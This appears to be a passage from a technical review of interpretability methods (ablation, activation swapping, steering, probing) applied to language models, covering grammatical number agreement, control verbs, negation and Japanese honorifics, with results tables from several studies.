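The remaining layers then run as usual on the edited state. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), Elazar and colleagues used this kind of removal in 2021 to estimate how much a feature contributes to a model's behaviour. They found that a probe's accuracy in reading a feature need not match the feature's importance to the task.

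Suppose the component is 3 for plural subjects, −1 for singular ones and 1 on average. Removal sets it to 0, which is closer to the singular value than to the plural one, so many experimenters set it to the average instead. Swapping replaces the 3 with the −1 from a matching singular sentence. Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction. Adding −6 times the direction changes the 3 to −3, a value the model never produces by itself, so a change in the output may reveal little about how the model normally works.

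A swap can replace a whole state, a few neurons or, as in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), only the component along one direction. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) instead reflects the component around its average, which doesn't require a second sentence. If the average is 1, for example, a value of 3 becomes −1.

Removal and swapping answer different questions. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measured both on pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Let $G$ be the average log-odds of the singular verb over the plural one after the singular sentence, and $G_{\text{pl}}$ the same quantity after the plural sentence. For any part of the model,

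$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{pl}}}$$

where $G_{\text{avg}}$ is the log-odds after setting that part to its average activity, and $G_{\text{swap}}$ the log-odds after giving it its activity from the plural sentence. If $G$ is 3, $G_{\text{pl}}$ is −3 and the swap brings the log-odds down to −1.5, the part has a sufficiency of 75%.

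Pythia-1B carries agreement mainly through one attention head and 18 of its 131,072 feed-forward neurons. It learned agreement within the first 2% of training, when it relied on two other heads and a larger set of neurons. Its accuracy then fell slightly, from 99.0% to 94.8%. So a model can change how it carries a feature while the feature remains just as useful in the text, which is one reason to expect retention to differ between models that predict equally well.

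A probe may also rely on different information than the model does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a model they had instructed to judge factual statements wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the state at layer 20 into features, then ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe and by influence on the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that were in both top-100 lists changed the answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed the answer for 6%, and removing random features changed it for 1%. A probe's score could therefore stay high through the last layer because of features that hardly affect the output.

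### From "men" to the verb

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) traced number agreement through Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. After "the men in the park", the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", even though the nearest noun, "park", is singular. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on what each attention and feed-forward block writes to the residual stream. They compared the model's predictions for singular and plural forms of 367 verbs, because a feature that affects "is" and "are" might concern something other than number.

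The input embedding of "men" marks it as plural, and the first feed-forward block adds further plural features. The information then takes two routes to "park", where the model predicts the verb. On the direct route, attention in the last layer reads "men" and writes a feature at "park" that favours plural verbs. The second route goes through "in", the word after the noun. Attention in the third layer writes number features there, and attention in the fifth layer uses them to write another plural-verb feature at "park".

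The model defaults to singular verbs at the output. The plural features work mainly by suppressing a component that favours singular verbs, and less by promoting plural verbs.

To test whether the model uses a plural feature, Solinsky and Pakhomov swapped its value on the noun between singular and plural versions of a sentence. The table gives the results for the strongest feature in each model's input embedding. A score of 1 means the swap changed the verb preference as much as changing the noun itself did.

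| Sentence type | Swap | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The men in the park" | Plural to singular | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| | Singular to plural | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| "The men that the dog sees" | Plural to singular | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| | Singular to plural | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| "The man that the dogs" | Plural to singular | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| | Singular to plural | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.96 |

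In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural marking has a much larger effect than adding it. All but one of the embedding features that affected the verb were plural features, and the exception was in Llama. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as its absence, which linguists call a privative system. This would explain why plural features work better than singular ones for changing the verb, since a noun without a plural mark is already singular.

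Llama only partly fits this account, because it marks the plural but adding the mark changes the verb more than removing it does. Redundancy may also contribute to the asymmetry in Pythia. For sentences like "the men in the park", eight plural features each moved the preference by 0.20 to 0.63 when swapped out, and these effects add up to about 3.5 times the full difference between singular and plural. If the model needs several of these features together, removing any one would have a large effect and adding one would have a small effect. But Gemma shows the same asymmetry with only one such feature for this sentence type, so redundancy can't be the whole explanation.

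Pythia-70M also has some features whose values differ between singular and plural nouns, but changing them made no difference to verb agreement. A probe for grammatical number could still use them. The test covered only verbs, so these features may help with something else, such as predicting "they" later in the text.

A model can also respond to an added feature that it doesn't normally use for the task. Adding one feature from the fifth layer at the end of a relative clause strongly promoted plural verbs. In normal operation, however, the feature follows the number of the noun inside the clause ("dog" in "The men that the dog sees"), not the subject of the next verb ("men"), so the model doesn't use it to make that verb agree with its subject. Successfully steering a model with a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, unless the feature also takes the right values on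 its own.

Many plural verbs, including French "sont" and Portuguese "são", share a feature in the unembedding, and there is another feature for singular verbs. This is more direct evidence for the shared number direction that the geometric explanation depends on. But these features relate to the number of the upcoming verb, so they would help a probe at "park" more than one at "men".

### Staying at a word or moving to another

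The plural helps predict the next token at "park" but hardly at "men", so once attention has copied it to "park", a model could lose it at "men" and still get the verb right. A probe would then show this useful feature fading at "men" but lasting at "park".

The depth at which attention copies a feature should also affect how long the feature stays at its own word. The direct route in Pythia-70M reads "men" in the last of six layers, so the plural has to remain available at that word almost to the end, a case of pre-caching. A model that finished copying halfway through could discard the plural in any of the many layers left. Retention at "men" could therefore differ between the two models even if number were equally useful to both. This is still a prediction, because Solinsky and Pakhomov did not probe for number at the noun across layers.

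In one tiny model, readable information had little effect on the output unless attention moved it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, to learn subject-verb agreement from template sentences. Probes identified the subject's number at least 99% of the time. Swapping states at the embedding stage had no effect on the verb, but swapping them after the second layer's attention fully restored the preference for the correct verb. In three of four training runs, blocking the single attention link from subject to verb in that layer cut accuracy to about 50%. The fourth run also used the first layer, and blocking the link in both layers also disrupted agreement.

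In Pythia-70M the copying is less precise. Solinsky and Pakhomov report that when the subject is plural, the model writes the plural-verb feature from the fifth layer onto every token of the clause that follows. Circuit sharing predicts this. It also counts against the strict version of the hypothesis, since the feature is present late in the network at positions where it doesn't help predict the next token.

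The extra copies can make the model's predictions worse. After "The boys that the mother", the next verb should be singular, but the copied feature pushes the prediction towards a plural verb. Removing the feature from the last token strengthened the preference for a singular verb. Clearing the feature at such positions would therefore reduce the training loss, but this small model has not learned to do so.

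### Probe, output head and behaviour

A model can also fail a task even when a probe finds the answer in its states. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested this in *Encoded but Not Decoded* with sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one leaving. If the verb were "told", Mary would be leaving, so choosing the name nearest to "leave" gives the right answer only for "told".

They used 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, and measured accuracy in three ways. The behavioural score is how often the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one when it answers a question or chooses a paraphrase. The output-head score is the logit lens's accuracy at its best layer. The probe score is a linear probe's accuracy at its best layer, using the states at the names and the second verb ("leave").

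| Model | Behaviour | Output head | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 0.594 | 0.708 | 0.938 |
| Qwen3-0.6B instruct | 0.510 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-14B instruct | 0.792 | 0.792 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 0.573 | 0.688 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 0.510 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| Gemma-4 E4B base | 0.562 | 0.604 | 0.604 |
| Gemma-4 E4B instruct | 0.469 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

In five of the seven models, the probe scores highest, followed by the output head and then behaviour. In Qwen3-14B, behaviour and the output head tie. The main exception is the base version of Gemma-4 E4B, whose probe does no better than its output head and only slightly better than its behaviour. Lu and colleagues suggest that Gemma's unusual architecture may keep its intermediate layers closer to the form that the unembedding reads. The largest gap between behaviour and the probe is in Qwen3-0.6B instruct,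 on questions about "promised" sentences, where behaviour scores 0.250 and the probe 0.903.

The ordering is weaker evidence than it looks, because the output head and the probe are each scored at their best layer, while the behaviour score involves no choice of layer. With 48 two-way questions, the best of many layers can score above 0.6 by chance, which could explain much of the ordering in the models with low scores.

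The high probe scores also don't show that the six smaller models represent who is leaving. Lu and colleagues retrained the probes while holding out one main verb at a time. On "promised" sentences, the probes for these models did much worse on the held-out verbs, because the probes had largely learned which verbs go with which answer.

Only Qwen3-14B passed this test, with an accuracy of 0.944 on unseen verbs. The model has the information, but whether it uses it depends on how the question is worded. When Lu and colleagues averaged over both orders of the answer options, it scored 0.938 and 0.958 on the same kind of sentence in two question formats, which left no gap to explain. In a third format it scored only 0.500.

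Steering and swapping also gave different results in Qwen3-0.6B instruct. Adding the probe's direction changed none of the answers at any strength, which is unsurprising if the probe mostly identifies the verb, but swapping in whole states from another sentence did change answers. Lu and colleagues measured the effect of swapping as the share of wrong answers fixed by a state from a correctly answered sentence, minus the share fixed by a state from a wrongly answered one. This difference peaked at 0.37, ten layers after the layer where the probe worked best. Qwen3-14B showed the same delay with a smaller peak of 0.19, while in two base models the difference peaked close to the probe's best layer.

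In Qwen3-14B, probes generalized well to new verbs from layer 12 to layer 25 of 40. Outside that range, they were less accurate or depended more on the verb. Swapping states at the names and the verb worked best at layer 27 and less well from layer 32. We would expect this if the relation between the words fades at those positions once later tokens have attended to it. However, the evidence comes from a few dozen sentences, and the probing and swapping used different prompts.

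### Negation

When a model processes negation, it turns one feature into another partway through its layers. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six models 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt without "not". The models preferred the right answer for 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet negation shifted the odds in the right direction for 95% to 98% of pairs. The models had therefore processed the word "not", but something else often outweighed its effect.

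In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, attention copies "not" to the negated word (such as "amphibian") in early layers. By layer 4, a linear classifier at that word can tell almost perfectly whether the prompt contains a negation. Around layer 14, attention carries the combined meaning of "not" and what it negates to the last token, where the logit lens shows words like "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". At least one middle layer promoted words that fit the negated meaning for more than 80% of prompts, while just over 30% showed evidence that these layers suppressed the original concept. Feed-forward blocks between roughly layers 17 and 25 turn the combined meaning into answers.

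Zhou and colleagues tested the role of attention by letting the last token attend only to itself and the first token, in a few layers at a time. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when they restricted layers around layer 14, rose when they restricted layers around layer 17, and changed little when they restricted much later layers. The attention heads around layer 17 promote familiar associations, such as "bird" after "An animal that cannot fly is a". Restricting attention in every layer from a well-chosen layer onwards raised accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B.

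Negation helps predict the next token here, but the final state only needs to favour "solid", not record the word "not". A late-layer probe for negation could therefore do badly at the last token because the model had already used the feature, so that result would not refute the hypothesis. The study didn't follow such a probe to the last layer. Its results also show a model using associations that make its predictions worse on these prompts, presumably because the same associations help with most text.

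### Honorifics and indirect refusal

Probe scores can be higher or lower than a model's behaviour would suggest. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, tested four features of Japanese in TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese–English model. One was honorifics, the verb forms that depend on the relationship between speaker and listener. Each feature had 56 items, and each item had two scenarios that called for different wording, such as a plain or an indirect refusal. Braun trained probes to distinguish the scenarios using the model's state at the end of the prompt, then checked how often the model's preferred continuation changed with the scenario.

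| Feature | Best probe accuracy | Preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| Honorifics | 0.959 | 0.929 |
| Indirect refusal | 0.953 | 0.429 |
| Unstated subject of a sentence | 0.476 | 0.768 |
| Verbs for in-group or out-group | 0.376 | 0.786 |

For honorifics, both measures are high. For indirect refusal, the probe does just as well, but the model's preference changes less than half the time. Braun attributes this gap to the dataset, because the two scenarios differ in wording unrelated to refusal, and the indirect answers are longer than the direct ones. A probe that picks up such wording could make a feature seem to survive when the model never represented it.

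Conversely, in the last two rows the probe fails but the scenario still affects the output. Braun suggests that the model computes these contrasts while generating the continuation. Later tokens can also attend directly to the scenario, so the last prompt token doesn't have to store it. A feature can therefore influence the output without being readable at the probed position.

The figures are tentative, and some conflict. For honorifics, the model preferred the right continuation in 55.4% of cases under one scenario and 33.9% under the other. With those accuracies, its preference could have changed on at most 89% of items, not 93%. Changing the scenario is also a weaker test than an intervention, because it alters many things in the prompt at once. Swapping only the component along the honorific direction between paired scenarios would test whether the model uses what the probe reads. Braun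 describes a similar swap of internal states but has not yet run it.
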